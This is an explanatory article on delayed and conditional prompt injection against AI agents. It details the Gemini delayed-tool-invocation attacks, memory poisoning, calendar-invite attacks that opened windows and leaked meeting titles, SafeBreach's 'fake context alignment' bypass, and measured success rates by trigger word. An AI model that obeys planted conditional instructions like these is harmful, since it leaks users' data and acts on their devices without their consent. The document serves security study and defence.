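# Delayed, conditional and multi-stage prompt injection

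## What is a delayed prompt injection, and what does a check on incoming content see?

A prompt injection is text in a language model's input that the model follows as an instruction, although the text's author has no authority to give one. McHugh (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection*, traces the discovery to 2022, when McHugh's company Preamble described the weakness as "command injection" and Simon Willison independently named it "prompt injection". In the earliest cases the attacker was the user, typing into the chat box. Kai Greshake and colleagues showed in 2023 that an attacker can also leave the text in a web page or an email for the victim's own software to fetch. This is called indirect prompt injection. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) attributes it to a mismatch of authority, in which content that should serve only as material for the user's task steers the system.

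In most published prompt injections, the model takes the harmful action as soon as it reads the injected text. In a delayed injection, the model acts later, and the system behaves normally until then. Many defences inspect outside content only once, when it arrives, so whether they stop a delayed attack depends on how much they can detect at that point.

### How an agent builds its context

A language model only produces text. An agent is a language model that can also call tools, for example to send mail or run code, to carry out a task. The model's only record of the conversation is its context, the text it receives as input for each output. A program around the model, called the framework, assembles the context from the operator's standing instructions, the user's messages, the model's earlier replies, tool results and any notes the agent stored from previous conversations.

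*Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) describes the usual tool-calling loop. The model emits a structured tool call, for example to read the inbox. The framework runs the tool and adds the result to the context as an observation. The model reads the longer context and either calls another tool or answers the user, and the framework caps the number of rounds. A turn is one user message and everything the agent does in response, and a session is a series of turns that share a context. An email the agent reads in one turn is still in the context when the user writes again, unless the framework trims or summarises the history.

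*ARGUS* (2026) lists several ways outside text can enter a model's input: retrieved documents, tool results, memory records, installed skills (reusable instructions for particular jobs), tool descriptions and messages from other agents. *Untrusted content* is anything in the input that neither the user nor the operator wrote. *CausalArmor* (2026) writes the context at step *t* as C_t = (U, H_t, S_t), where U is the user's request, H_t is the trusted material from the operator's side, and S_t is the set of untrusted spans, each of them one tool result. A defender can track these parts separately, but the model receives them as a single run of text.

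*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with an older attack that looks similar. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a field meant for data. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database engine never treats the field as a command. A language model has no equivalent guarantee, because it only predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from its input. If a recruiter asks a model to score a CV that contains hidden text telling it to approve the candidate, the request and the hidden text both pass through the same prediction. David C calls such a system an "inherently confusable deputy" because a less privileged outsider can get it to use its privileges, and no known patch rules this out.

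Developers wrap each stretch of text in role tags that label it as coming from the operator, the user, a tool or the model's own reasoning, and they train the model to rank these sources. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether a model's internal representation of a text's source follows its tag. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different tags and trained a simple classifier to identify the tag from the model's internal activations. They then ran the classifier on a short conversation in which they had relabelled every part, including the model's reasoning, as the user's. The classifier still gave the reasoning passages an 85% probability of being the model's own reasoning and a 2% probability of being user text, so the passages' style outweighed their label. That case study used one open model, gpt-oss-20b, but they report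 the same pattern in other models for user-style text inside tool results. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file, the attack succeeded 2% of the time where the measured role confusion was lowest and 70% where it was highest.

### One email, two turns

Suppose an assistant can read and send a user's mail. An attacker sends the user an otherwise ordinary email in which one sentence tells the assistant to forward the user's mail to an outside address if the user says "thanks". The attacker doesn't need to do anything more. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (Szczepaniak, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) builds its study around this case and pairs it with an otherwise identical email that requests the forwarding with no condition.

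In the first turn, the user asks for a summary of new messages. The agent calls its mail-reading tool, which returns emails containing the attacker's sentence, and writes an accurate summary. In the second turn, the user types "thanks". The framework sends the model the whole context again: the request, the emails, the summary and the new message. The condition now holds, and if the attack works, the agent calls the forwarding tool.

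| Step | Immediate injection | Conditional injection |
|---|---|---|
| Turn 1: the user asks for a summary | Agent reads the inbox | Agent reads the inbox |
| Attacker's sentence enters the context | Requests forwarding now | Requests forwarding once the user says "thanks" |
| Rest of turn 1 | Agent forwards the mail and may also write the summary | Agent writes the summary |
| Turn 2: the user says "thanks" | Agent replies politely | Agent forwards the mail |

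The injection in the right-hand column suits an attacker who cannot watch the conversation. In the threat model of Szczepaniak and colleagues, the attacker controls only the content that the agent retrieves, and has no access to the operator's instructions, the user's messages or the model's weights. The attacker can still safely guess that almost any user will type "thanks" sooner or later, and people type it when they have stopped paying close attention. Szczepaniak and colleagues add that a conditional injection supplements the user's request, while an immediate one competes with it. The user gets the summary they asked for, and the forwarding happens afterwards, seemingly in response to the user's own word. The models tested in the study obeyed the conditional version more often, though other models might not.

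### A precise definition

A conditional injection has three parts: a payload that states the harmful action, a later event that acts as the trigger, and a condition word such as "if", "when" or "once" that links them. Szczepaniak and colleagues call this kind of injection an explosive prompt and add an optional fourth part, a persuasive framing that gives the model a reason to comply, such as a claim that the request comes from an auditor. Ordinary injections may also include such a framing.

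Let the content enter the context at turn *i*, and let H be the set of tool calls that the attacker wants. The attack succeeds as a conditional injection if

1. the agent makes no call in H at turn *i* or at any later turn before *j*;
2. the condition holds at turn *j*, where *j* > *i*;
3. the agent makes a call in H at turn *j*, and would not have made it without the planted content.

The formula in *Defusing Explosive Prompts* is stricter than the three clauses above because it requires the agent's calls at the moment of reading to be exactly those it would have made with a clean document, not just free of harmful calls. It is looser because it allows *j* = *i*, although the paper's verbal definition puts the trigger in a later turn. The paper's experiments use a test close to the three clauses. The test records the turn at which the malicious call fires, and counts an attack as dormant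 only if it did nothing in the first turn and fired in the second.

An injection is conditional if its text asks the model to wait for a trigger, but the model may not wait. Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest model in the study, carried out some conditional requests as soon as it read them, before anyone had said anything. A count of successes that ignores the turn on which the model acted would include these cases as if the trigger had caused them.

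A trigger does not have to be a phrase. The generator that produced the study's training data uses 24 triggers, including set words, activities such as summarising email, and properties of a message such as containing a certain letter. The study also describes, but does not test, conditions on the user's identity, their employer or the date, which would let an attacker target one person without the injection activating for anyone else.

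### Neighbouring ideas

MITRE, an American non-profit that maintains widely used catalogues of attack techniques, lists triggered prompt injection as a separate technique. Its ATLAS catalogue of attacks on AI systems already had entries for direct and indirect prompt injection when MITRE added "Triggered" in November 2025, with the maturity label "Demonstrated". The new entry covers injections that an adversary sets off through "a user action or event that occurs within the victim's environment". The email in the running example falls under both the indirect and triggered entries, because the first describes how the text arrives and the second describes what sets it off.

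ATLAS uses the word "trigger" more broadly than the definition above. MITRE's *Activation Triggers* includes incoming emails and newly added documents that start an agent running. Suppose an agent processes every new email automatically, and one of them makes it leak a file as soon as it reads the message. The email's arrival triggered the agent, but the injection is immediate because it contained no condition and the agent acted on it right away. MITRE's *Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application* describes an attacker planting text in a victim's system, where it stays for a long time before any AI reads it. If an agent opens a support ticket that has been unread for a year and immediately follows an injection in it, that injection is also immediate, because an injection is delayed only when time passes between the agent reading it and acting on it.

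Conditional injections most closely resemble backdoors. An attacker who can tamper with a model's training data or weights can teach it to behave normally until a chosen cue appears, then misbehave. Szczepaniak and colleagues call their explosive prompt "a backdoor without training-time access". Backdoors require much more access. MITRE's entry for inserting a backdoor trigger pairs that technique with poisoning the model, so the adversary must already have altered the model and must then put the cue into its input. The email's sender has altered nothing, and the user supplies the cue without knowing it. A backdoored model also carries its rule into every conversation, whereas the email's rule exists only as a sentence in one context and disappears with that context unless the agent has copied it somewhere more durable.

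### Four ways to delay

Waiting for a trigger is one of four forms of delay that researchers have described. In this form the content states the whole harmful action and makes it depend on a later event, as the email does with the word "thanks".

An injection can also survive in persistent state that an agent keeps and reuses later, such as stored memories and saved skills. For example, a web page leads an agent to save a note that a certain address should be copied on invoices. A week later, in a new session, the user asks the agent to send an invoice, and the agent copies that address. *Plant, Persist, Trigger* (2026), an experimental study of this form, distinguishes three events that a single success rate would combine: whether the agent stored the planted instruction, whether the instruction fired in the same session, and whether it fired in a fresh one.

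A staged payload leads the agent to fetch or open further instructions, which contain the harmful part. For example, a bug report might point a coding agent to a setup guide on an outside website, where the attacker can write anything, even after the agent's operator has examined the report.

A split payload comes in pieces, none of which contains the whole harmful instruction. One shared document might define "the archive" as an outside address, while another contains an instruction to send finished reports to the archive.

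In a model of an injection's parts, McHugh classifies delayed tool calls as privilege escalation, fetched instructions as payload and splitting as concealment, and records persistence in a separate field. An attacker can therefore combine them. For example, a page could plant a memory that waits for a phrase and then sends the agent to a second page. The classification of delayed tool calls is open to dispute, though. McHugh lists them with role-play and other jailbreaks as ways to defeat a model's refusal training. Szczepaniak and colleagues argue that a conditional injection defeats nothing, because the model follows the conditional instruction as it ordinarily would and is mistaken only about whose instruction it is. If they are right, training a model to refuse harmful requests more firmly will not by itself solve the problem, since forwarding mail is harmless when the user wants it.

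### What the check has in front of it

An entry check is a defence that inspects untrusted content once, when it enters the context. It may be a classifier, a separate model trained on examples of injections. Meta's Prompt Guard 2, for example, scores the raw text, and the operator sets the score above which text is kept out. The check may also be a filter that searches for known bad phrases, though David C warns against this because an attacker can reword a request in endless ways. Or it may be a rule that restricts the agent's tools whenever the agent handles untrusted content, regardless of the wording. Such a rule would still allow searching and reading but suspend the tools that *CausalArmor* calls privileged, those that execute, write or send.

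In the running example, the classifier receives everything the attacker wrote, because the condition word, the trigger and the payload are all in the email. But honest emails contain sentences of the same form, such as a colleague's request to forward a contract to accounts once it is signed. To tell the two apart, the classifier has to judge from the text alone what the sentence will do to an agent later. Szczepaniak and colleagues argue that the conditional construction is itself a recognisable mark, which detectors miss mainly because their training data lacked examples, and they want the defence at the point of entry. David C would put more weight on fixed safeguards that limit what the system can do, whatever text has reached the model.

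The tool rule has a different problem. In the first turn it has nothing to stop, because the agent only reads mail and writes a summary. In the second turn the only new input is one word from the user, who is entitled to give orders. Whether the rule stops the attack depends on how long the agent counts as handling untrusted content. David C relays a principle from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model processing a party's information should have no more privileges than that party has. If processing ends with the turn, the agent has its sending tool back when the user says "thanks". If it lasts as long as the email remains in the context, the agent cannot forward the mail, but it also cannot send anything else for the rest of the session. A delayed instruction got past the limits on the tools of Google's Gemini, a case that Szczepaniak and colleagues list among the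 forerunners of their work.

The other forms of delay give an entry check less to read. With a staged payload, the check sees only a link, and the page behind it may not exist yet. With a split payload, it sees one harmless-looking piece at a time. An instruction stored in memory passed the check once, as part of a web page, but it returns in a later session as the agent's own note, and a framework that treats the agent's notes as trusted will not inspect it again. In each case, the check judges the content at turn *i*, but the harm depends on what happens between then and turn *j*. Delayed injections therefore raise the question of how much any defence of this kind can establish by checking content only once.

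## How did a delayed instruction get past Gemini's limits on its tools?

Google's assistant had a tool rule of the kind just described, which lasted only until the end of the turn. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who publishes as Embrace The Red, found it in November 2023 while testing Bard, which Google later renamed Gemini. The assistant could use add-on tools, called Extensions, for flights, hotels, YouTube and Google Workspace. Only the Workspace tool could read the user's own email and documents. When Rehberger had Gemini analyse content that contained planted instructions, it called four Extensions in one go, but not Workspace. In a 2024 blog post, *Google Gemini*, he inferred from which tools ran that once untrusted content has arrived, Gemini will not call Workspace for the rest of that turn.

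Unlike a planted flight search, which reveals nothing private, a planted Workspace call copies private text into the context. An attacker could then use a second weakness to send that text out of the conversation. Google had already fixed one such weakness, in which the assistant displayed an image whose web address contained the user's data. Loading the image sent the data to the attacker.

### The 2024 demonstration, turn by turn

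Rehberger tested whether an instruction planted in one turn could make the assistant call Workspace in a later one. He used an email and a harmless document about cats, stored in the user's Drive.

1. The attacker sends the email. Its text directs the assistant to print a sentence in its reply, and that sentence tells the assistant to find and print a certain document when the user makes a new request.
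2. The user asks Gemini to retrieve the email. Gemini reads it and replies, and the planted sentence is now part of the conversation. Gemini doesn't fetch the document.
3. The user asks for something else. Gemini calls the Workspace tool and prints the document.

| | Turn 1: the user asks for the email | Turn 2: the user's next request |
|---|---|---|
| Did untrusted content arrive in this turn? | Yes | No |
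| Is untrusted content in the context? | Yes | Yes |
| Did the user ask for the document? | No | No |
| Can the planted instruction get a Workspace call? | No | Yes |

As far as Rehberger could tell, the rule depended only on the first row. A rule based on the second row would have stopped the attack, but with the drawback for the user's own requests noted earlier. The third row is the one that matters for security and the hardest to test, because the context contains no reliable record of who asked for what.

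This attack differs from the email example in the previous section in two ways. The attacker didn't have to guess a trigger word, because any new request would work. The planted text also made Gemini repeat the instruction in its reply, so by the second turn it was in a message Gemini had written. A defence that treats only retrieved text as untrusted would not cover that message.

Gemini showed the document only to its owner, so no data left the conversation. Rehberger therefore called the impact limited, but warned that it would be high if someone found a new way to send data out or if Google added tools that could write data. He had reported the method in November 2023, and Google confirmed that it was tracking the issue. According to the technology news site Techzine, Google restricted how Gemini displayed links but did nothing further about delayed tool calls, because nobody knew of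 a remaining way to get the data out.

### False entries in Gemini's memory

By late 2024, paying subscribers could let Gemini use a memory tool to store facts about them and reuse those facts in later conversations. Gemini generally refused to call this tool while processing untrusted content, but Rehberger got past the refusal with the same method. He published the result on Embrace The Red in February 2025 as *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation*.

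In the demonstration, the user uploads a document about Albert Einstein and asks for a summary. Planted text at the start of the document makes Gemini end the summary with a sentence telling Gemini to save certain facts if the user types "yes", "sure" or "no". The planted text also makes Gemini close by offering to tell the user more about Einstein. The user answers "yes", and Gemini saves that the user has a certain nickname, is 102 years old, likes ice cream and cookies, and thinks the Earth is flat. Rehberger then asks Gemini his age to check that it will use what it saved.

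Here the attacker wrote both the trigger and the question that would elicit it. The user had only to accept an ordinary offer.

When Gemini used the memory tool, it notified the user with an indicator that linked to the page of saved facts, where the user could review them. The indicator appeared only after the tool call, but Rehberger recommended asking for confirmation before saving. He also recommended requiring the user's approval for every sensitive tool call in a conversation once untrusted content has entered it.

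Google rated the problem as an abuse risk with low likelihood and low impact, and told Rehberger that the product team might still fix it. In a statement to Ars Technica, reprinted by Fudzilla, Google attributed the low likelihood to the attack's reliance on phishing or otherwise tricking the user into summarising a malicious document. That description is fair, and Rehberger also compares the method to phishing, but people use summarisers on documents that others wrote, so the user doesn't have to do anything unusual. The low impact rating is easier to defend, because the demonstration planted a few false facts that the user could find. Rehberger replied that the harm to an individual user could still be significant.

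### Calendar invitations and other agents' tools

Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, applied the method to three Google products: Gemini on the web, Gemini on phones, and Google Assistant. Their attacker knows the victim's email address and sends an invitation or an email, or shares a document. The planted text is visible, for example in a meeting title, and enters the context when the victim asks about upcoming events. They ran every test on their own accounts.

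They sorted 14 attack scenarios into five classes.

| Class | Scenarios, with the risk rating each received |
|---|---|
| Short-term context poisoning: planted text changes what the assistant tells the user | Abusive messages (high), promotion of an investment (medium), phishing (very high) |
| Long-term memory poisoning | Disinformation through saved facts (low) |
| Tool misuse: the agent that read the planted text acts on it with its own tools | Deleting or adding calendar events (medium) |
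| Automatic agent invocation: another agent's tools carry out the attack | Opening a window (critical), switching on a boiler (high), switching lights (high) |
| Automatic app invocation: the assistant opens other apps on the phone | Downloading a file (medium), locating the user (high), streaming the user's video over Zoom (critical), leaking meeting titles (very high), leaking emails (critical), a self-spreading worm (critical) |

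Delay matters most in the last two classes. Gemini has several agents, including one that reads the calendar and one that controls the home, and an orchestrator, the model that talks to the user and assigns tasks to the agents. Google had limited how they interact. Only the orchestrator may start an agent, and each agent returns only its output, not its context. An instruction that the calendar agent reads therefore cannot start the home agent directly.

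But the calendar agent outputs a list of meetings, and one of the titles is the attacker's instruction. The list goes to the orchestrator, which reads the meetings to the user. When the user says "thanks", the orchestrator starts the home agent and the window opens. The orchestrator is allowed to start agents, so this breaks none of the limits on the agents. *Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026), published by Or Yair's employer, the security company SafeBreach, later confirmed the reason for the delay. Google's safeguards stopped a planted instruction from starting an unrelated agent at once, so the researchers borrowed Rehberger's method.

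The app attacks reopened a way to send data out of Gemini, which Google had relied on keeping closed. In one test, Nassi and colleagues used two invitations. The first made Gemini write a web address containing the titles of the user's meetings, and the second made it open that address once the user said "thanks". Six meeting titles reached an outside server through the phone's browser. Rehberger had warned in 2024 that delayed tool calls would become serious if there were a new way to get data out.

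Nassi and colleagues did not demonstrate all 14 scenarios. They argued that phishing was possible because the investment test had already shown the user a link chosen by the attacker, and they based their argument for the worm on the email leak. For disinformation in saved memory, they relied on Rehberger's demonstration.

### What "very likely" means in the ratings

Nassi and colleagues adapted ISO/SAE 21434, a standard for rating cybersecurity risks in cars. They scored each threat's impact on money, daily operations, safety and privacy, and kept the worst of the four scores. For likelihood, they averaged six scores from 0 to 3, covering equipment, expertise, the window of opportunity, knowledge of the target, preparation time and the user's part in the attack. A higher score means an easier attack. They then used a matrix to combine impact and likelihood into a risk rating.

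As they describe it, a typical attack needs a laptop (3), a computing graduate's skills (2), no particular timing (3), the victim's email address (2), less than a day (3) and an everyday request from the user (2). The average is 15/6 = 2.5, just above the 2.4 at which "very likely" begins. None of the six scores measures how often the assistant obeyed, so "very likely" means that the attack is easy to mount. An attack that worked once in fifty attempts would get the same score as one that never failed.

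Nassi and colleagues report that 73% of the threats pose a high to critical risk, but their list puts 10 of the 14 scenarios in that range, which is 71%. They may have counted the Zoom attack twice, since their summary table has a second line for it and they also carried it out by email. That would give 11 out of 15, which is 73%.

They also estimated the risk that would remain if a vendor added five safeguards, including a ban on starting agents after a tool has brought in outside data. They assumed that an attacker would then need AI expertise, a cluster of graphics processors, inside knowledge of the safeguards and several months. Those assumptions give an average score of 7/6, or 1.17, which counts as "unlikely" because it is below 1.2, and no scenario rates above medium. One more point on any factor would have raised the average to 1.33 and returned the six worst scenarios to high. The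 lower ratings therefore depend on a guess about how hard the safeguards would be to get around, and SafeBreach soon had evidence about that.

### Google's fixes and the voice assistant

Nassi and colleagues reported their findings on 22 February 2025 to Google, which asked for 90 days to respond. In a June statement to them, Google described the work as theoretical, although they had given it video recordings. Google said it now required the user's explicit approval for more actions, including risky operations on Workspace data, across applications and on devices. It said it had also improved its detection of suspicious links, deployed a classifier to filter out malicious instructions, and rerun the researchers' prompts with many variations to check the result. A blog post by Google (2025) presents confirmations and classifiers as two of five layers of defence in Gemini. Nassi and colleagues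 write that these layers were either missing or ineffective when they ran their tests.

SafeBreach then looked for attacks that still worked against Gemini's voice assistant. It switched from calendar entries to phone notifications, so anyone who could send the victim a WhatsApp, Slack or text message could plant an instruction. Voice also suits a delayed attack because the assistant turns on the microphone whenever it asks a question, so a second turn follows almost automatically.

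Text planted in a notification could still change what Gemini told the user. SafeBreach's researcher got Gemini to announce an invented message from one of the user's real contacts without knowing any contact's name beforehand. But the old way of reaching tools no longer worked. Gemini refused every time the planted text told it to open the window after the user replied "yes" or "thanks".

The researcher then tried variations and found that Gemini opened the window if the user asked for it outright, or if the planted text led Gemini to ask the user whether to open it and the user said "yes". The researcher deduced that a safeguard now compared the user's last message with Gemini's last output, and allowed the tool call if the two together amounted to a request for it.

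If the deduction is right, this safeguard is much better than the turn rule because it checks whether the user seems to have asked for the action. But it judges this partly from Gemini's own output, which planted text can shape. SafeBreach made Gemini ask the question about the window in a way the user would miss, either in a language the user didn't speak or as link text, which the voice assistant shows on screen but doesn't read aloud. Gemini then asked a harmless question out loud. When the user said "yes", the safeguard counted that as an answer to the question about the window. SafeBreach calls this fake context alignment.

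The researcher used it to regain most of what Google's changes had blocked. The attack again controlled home appliances and streamed the user's video over Zoom, though for the Zoom recording the researcher had set up the test phone so that a trusted web address led to a local server. It also got Gemini to save a false name for the user and schedule a daily reading of the user's recent messages. SafeBreach's delayed instructions in the calendar had never got Gemini to save a memory or schedule a recurring task, and SafeBreach suspects that Google had a stricter check on these long-term features. But Rehberger's delayed instruction had got Gemini to write to memory through an uploaded document, and neither side has explained the difference.

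SafeBreach reported the findings on 17 August 2025, less than two months after Google's statement to Nassi and colleagues. The attack needed ordinary language and persistence, not the cluster and months of preparation in the earlier estimate. Google's safeguards were not the five in that estimate, so the attack doesn't directly refute it, but it suggests that the estimate overestimated what attackers would need.

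On 14 November 2025 Google confirmed that improvements to its content classifier had mitigated both the notification attacks and the delayed tool calls. Google made the change on its servers, so users had nothing to install (The Hacker News, 2026). SafeBreach reports Google's confirmation but describes no retest of its own. The classifier improvements strengthened the check on incoming content, but Google has not said whether it also changed what counts as the user's consent.

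### Rehberger's 2026 talk

Rehberger returned to the method in a talk at the [un]prompted security conference in March 2026. The closest source to a first-hand account is the abstract in Thinkst's catalogue entry, *Your Agent Works for Me Now* (2026). According to the abstract, the talk covers delayed tool calls that get past existing safeguards, with attacks on Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot among the examples. An unsigned summary of the transcript, also titled *Your Agent Works for Me Now* (2026), gives more detail but wrongly presents the method as new.

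According to the summary, Rehberger showed four cases. An email made Gemini call its Workspace tool on the next turn and read a sensitive document, and Google's security team reproduced this. A shared document made a Google Home speaker play a message he chose, which got around Google's fix for the attacks by Nassi and colleagues. A file made Copilot write to its long-term memory, which Microsoft has since fixed. A document changed a personality setting in ChatGPT, and OpenAI classed the report as a guardrail matter, outside its security process. The summary gives no dates for the Gemini tests, so they may predate Google's classifier update of November 2025.

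When asked whether the restriction on tools was fundamentally flawed, Rehberger called it a step in the right direction and attributed the remaining gap to the platform's design. In *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) writes for Google's security team that nobody solves this problem once and moves on. Gavish lists user confirmation and rules on which tools may follow which, all managed through a central policy engine that staff can reconfigure quickly. Google also generates variants of each newly discovered attack and retrains its detectors on them. Gavish doesn't explain whether the rules on tool sequences apply across turns, which determines whether they stop a delayed instruction.

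### Did Gemini take the user's reply as permission?

According to Rehberger, the memory attack works because Gemini treats the injected instruction as a direct instruction from the user once the user types the trigger word. He could be describing the product's safeguards or the model.

The evidence for the first reading is good. In 2024, Gemini could not use the Workspace tool while reading the email, but it could as soon as the user wrote again, whatever the user wrote. In 2025, SafeBreach found that "yes" opened the window only after a matching question. Google's software was treating the user's message as authorization, at first in general and later for a specific action.

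There is weaker evidence that the model itself took the user's message as permission. The trigger in the 2024 email was any new request, and a question about something else doesn't approve a search of the user's Drive. Saying "thanks" doesn't approve opening a window either. In these cases the model may have followed a rule in its context once the condition was met, without treating the user's message as permission. The memory attack could have tested this, because its three trigger words included "no". If Gemini had saved the false facts after the user declined the offer, permission would have been an unlikely explanation. Rehberger's account shows only what happened after a "yes".

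A clean test would keep the planted text fixed, vary the user's reply between consent, refusal and something irrelevant, and count how often the tool runs. None of these demonstrations did this. Controlled experiments by Szczepaniak and colleagues, covered in the next section, offer indirect evidence. In their tests, closings such as "thanks" and "bye" worked better than cues built on action verbs, which fits poorly with the idea that the trigger must sound like an order. They also note that by the trigger turn the planted instruction is in the conversation history, which the model trusts more than a fresh tool result. This fits their view that the model is mistaken only about whose instruction it follows, in which case "thanks" would only determine when it acts.

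According to the summary of the 2026 talk's transcript, Rehberger offered another hypothesis. He suggested that a delayed trigger draws more of the model's attention to the payload by repeating it, and that a document's title may also steer the model towards a particular tool. The summary describes no experiment that tests these ideas.

### Successes without success rates

Rehberger's 2024 video showed that an attack could get past the turn rule, and SafeBreach's recordings showed the same for the safeguard that replaced it. The demonstrations give almost no evidence of how often such attacks succeed, because the researchers adjusted their wording until something worked, published that version, and did not count the failures. They also give no comparison with the same request in an immediate form, repeated equally often on the same version of the product, so it is unknown how much of the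 success came from the delay.

SafeBreach's 100% refusal rate has the same weakness, because SafeBreach doesn't give the number of attempts. At the usual 95% confidence level, ten refusals in a row would still be compatible with an attack that works about a quarter of the time, and thirty with one that works about one time in ten. Google says it tested its fixes extensively but gives no figures in its statements.

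The only published success rate for a Google assistant comes from trials that Szczepaniak and colleagues ran in August 2026, nine months after Google confirmed its classifier fix. Half of the 30 conditional injections they tried on Google Assistant succeeded, and none of the 30 immediate ones did. With so few trials, the true rate for conditional injections could be anywhere from about 33% to 67%. It is also unclear what they counted as a success. In their general protocol, they plant the injection in a code repository and check whether stolen data reaches the attacker, but the outcomes they list for Google Assistant are controlling home devices, locating the user, deleting calendar events and streaming video.

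Even so, a rate near 50% is hard to explain if Google had blocked the method. The wording may have differed from the version that Gemini refused in 2025, or Google Assistant may have had weaker protection than the Gemini voice assistant that SafeBreach tested. Nobody published a rate for 2023 or 2025, so we can't tell from the 50% whether three rounds of fixes had made the attack less reliable.

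## Are models more likely to obey an instruction that waits for a trigger?

Szczepaniak and colleagues gave seven language models the same harmful requests in two versions, one asking for the action immediately and the other asking for it after a trigger. The demonstrations on Gemini did not include this comparison. On average, the models carried out 16.5% of the conditional requests and 2.4% of the immediate ones, and every model obeyed the conditional version more often. The gap ranged from 2 percentage points on two models to 34 on another. The evidence for what causes the gap is much weaker than the evidence that it exists.

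### 896 matched pairs

The two requests in each pair share the attacker's goal, the document carrying the injection and the tools available to the agent, and differ only in phrasing. There are 896 pairs, about 100 for each of nine goals, including financial fraud, credential theft and data exfiltration. The researchers ran them in AgentDojo, a public test environment that simulates a bank, a Slack workspace, a travel service and an office suite. Tool calls take effect within the simulation, so a payment the agent sends leaves the simulated account.

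Every episode has the same two turns as the email example, a harmless request followed by a message containing the trigger. Episodes with an immediate injection also end with the trigger message, so the model has two chances to obey either kind of injection.

An attack succeeds if, in either turn, the model calls a tool on a fixed list for the attacker's goal and the call runs. For financial fraud, the list contains the tools that send, schedule or change a payment. An attack doesn't count as successful if the model only announces a payment. The rule covers the tool and the format of the call but not the recipient, so it could count a harmless payment as an attack. This can't have happened often, because the same user requests led to almost no such calls in the immediate episodes on five of the seven models.

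Szczepaniak and colleagues also recorded whether the simulated applications changed in any way. They describe this as a looser measure that includes harmless changes, so it should be higher than the attack success rate. On Grok-4.20 it was lower, 30.4% against 34.2%, so at least one in nine of the successful calls changed nothing. That is too few to affect the main result, but it weakens their claim that every success is a real change of state.

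### Results by model

The table shows the percentage of the 896 pairs in which each attack succeeded. The last two columns show the turn in which the conditional injections fired.

| Model | Immediate | Conditional | Conditional, turn 1 | Conditional, turn 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.20 | 0.0 | 34.2 | 0.3 | 33.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.1 | 26.1 | 0.0 | 26.1 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 3.0 | 19.4 | 2.6 | 17.1 |
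| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.4 | 18.6 | 10.3 | 12.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.0 | 13.1 | 0.2 | 12.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.0 | 2.1 | 0.0 | 2.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.0 | 2.1 | 0.1 | 2.0 |
| Mean | 2.4 | 16.5 | | |

With this many pairs, the estimates are fairly precise. The 95% interval for Grok-4.20 runs from 31.1% to 37.3%, and even the 2-point gaps on the Qwen models are statistically significant. Llama-3.1-8B accounts for most of the average for immediate injections. Without it, the averages are 0.5% for immediate injections and 16.2% for conditional ones.

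Szczepaniak and colleagues conclude that conditional phrasing helps an attacker most against the models that best resist immediate injections, which they describe as the more capable and better aligned ones. Grok-4.20 and Llama-3.1-70B fit this pattern, but the Qwen models don't. Five of the seven models refused almost every immediate injection, yet they obeyed between 2.1% and 34.2% of the conditional ones, so a low rate on immediate injections doesn't predict the rate on conditional ones. Size doesn't explain the difference, since Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-70B are about equally large. The Qwen models often flagged the injected text as a phishing attempt, which suggests a difference in training, but the experiment didn't test this.

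### Did the models wait?

A second turn alone does not explain why the conditional version did better. The user sent the same second message in the immediate episodes, and no model carried out the injection in that turn.

Szczepaniak and colleagues found that cleanly delayed attacks, which fired only in the second turn, made up nearly all the conditional successes on Llama-3.1-70B, about 99% on Grok-4.20, 98% on GPT-4.1 and 87% on Gemini-2.5-flash.

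Llama-3.1-8B is the exception. It made the harmful call in the first turn of 10.3% of its conditional episodes. It sometimes repeated the call in the second turn, so the rates for the two turns add up to more than its total. Only 8.4% of its episodes contain a cleanly delayed attack, less than half of its 18.6% success rate and well below its 13.4% on immediate injections. An attacker who needs the action to wait can therefore get the delay on this model, but with a lower success rate than an immediate injection. Szczepaniak and colleagues attribute this to a weak model that follows injected instructions more or less indiscriminately, whether or not the condition holds.

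In every conditional episode of the experiment, the user's second message contains the trigger, so the results cannot show how often a model would have acted on a different message. In Rehberger's 2024 attack on Gemini, any new request was enough to set off the instruction. The large differences between kinds of trigger suggest that the models did respond to the words, but episodes with the wrong trigger would have shown whether they did.

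### Which triggers work

The pairs use three families of trigger. Closings are phrases people use to end a conversation, such as "thanks" and "bye". Agentic cues contain verbs that describe the agent's own work. The researchers call the third family meta references and give no examples of it. The table shows the success rate of conditional injections for each family, in per cent.

| Model | Meta references | Agentic cues | Closings |
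|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.20 | 2.3 | 19.3 | 59.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.0 | 20.6 | 40.4 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 2.3 | 13.5 | 31.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.1 | 15.6 | 24.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.5 | 5.3 | 24.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.0 | 1.1 | 3.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.0 | 2.9 | 2.1 |

Closings had the highest rate on every model except Qwen2.5-72B, where all the rates are close to zero. The overall rates therefore depend on the mix of triggers. Szczepaniak and colleagues don't state the mix, but the reported rates imply that closings made up about 43% of the pairs, agentic cues 41% and meta references 15%. An attacker who used only closings could expect a rate closer to 60% than to 34% on Grok-4.20.

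"Thanks" must have been effective in these results because of how the models handled the conversation. The user's low attention at a closing can't explain it, because nobody was watching in any of the episodes. "Thanks" may work because it gives the model nothing else to do, which leaves the planted instruction as the only task in the context. An agentic cue brings its own task, which the model may do instead of the planted one.

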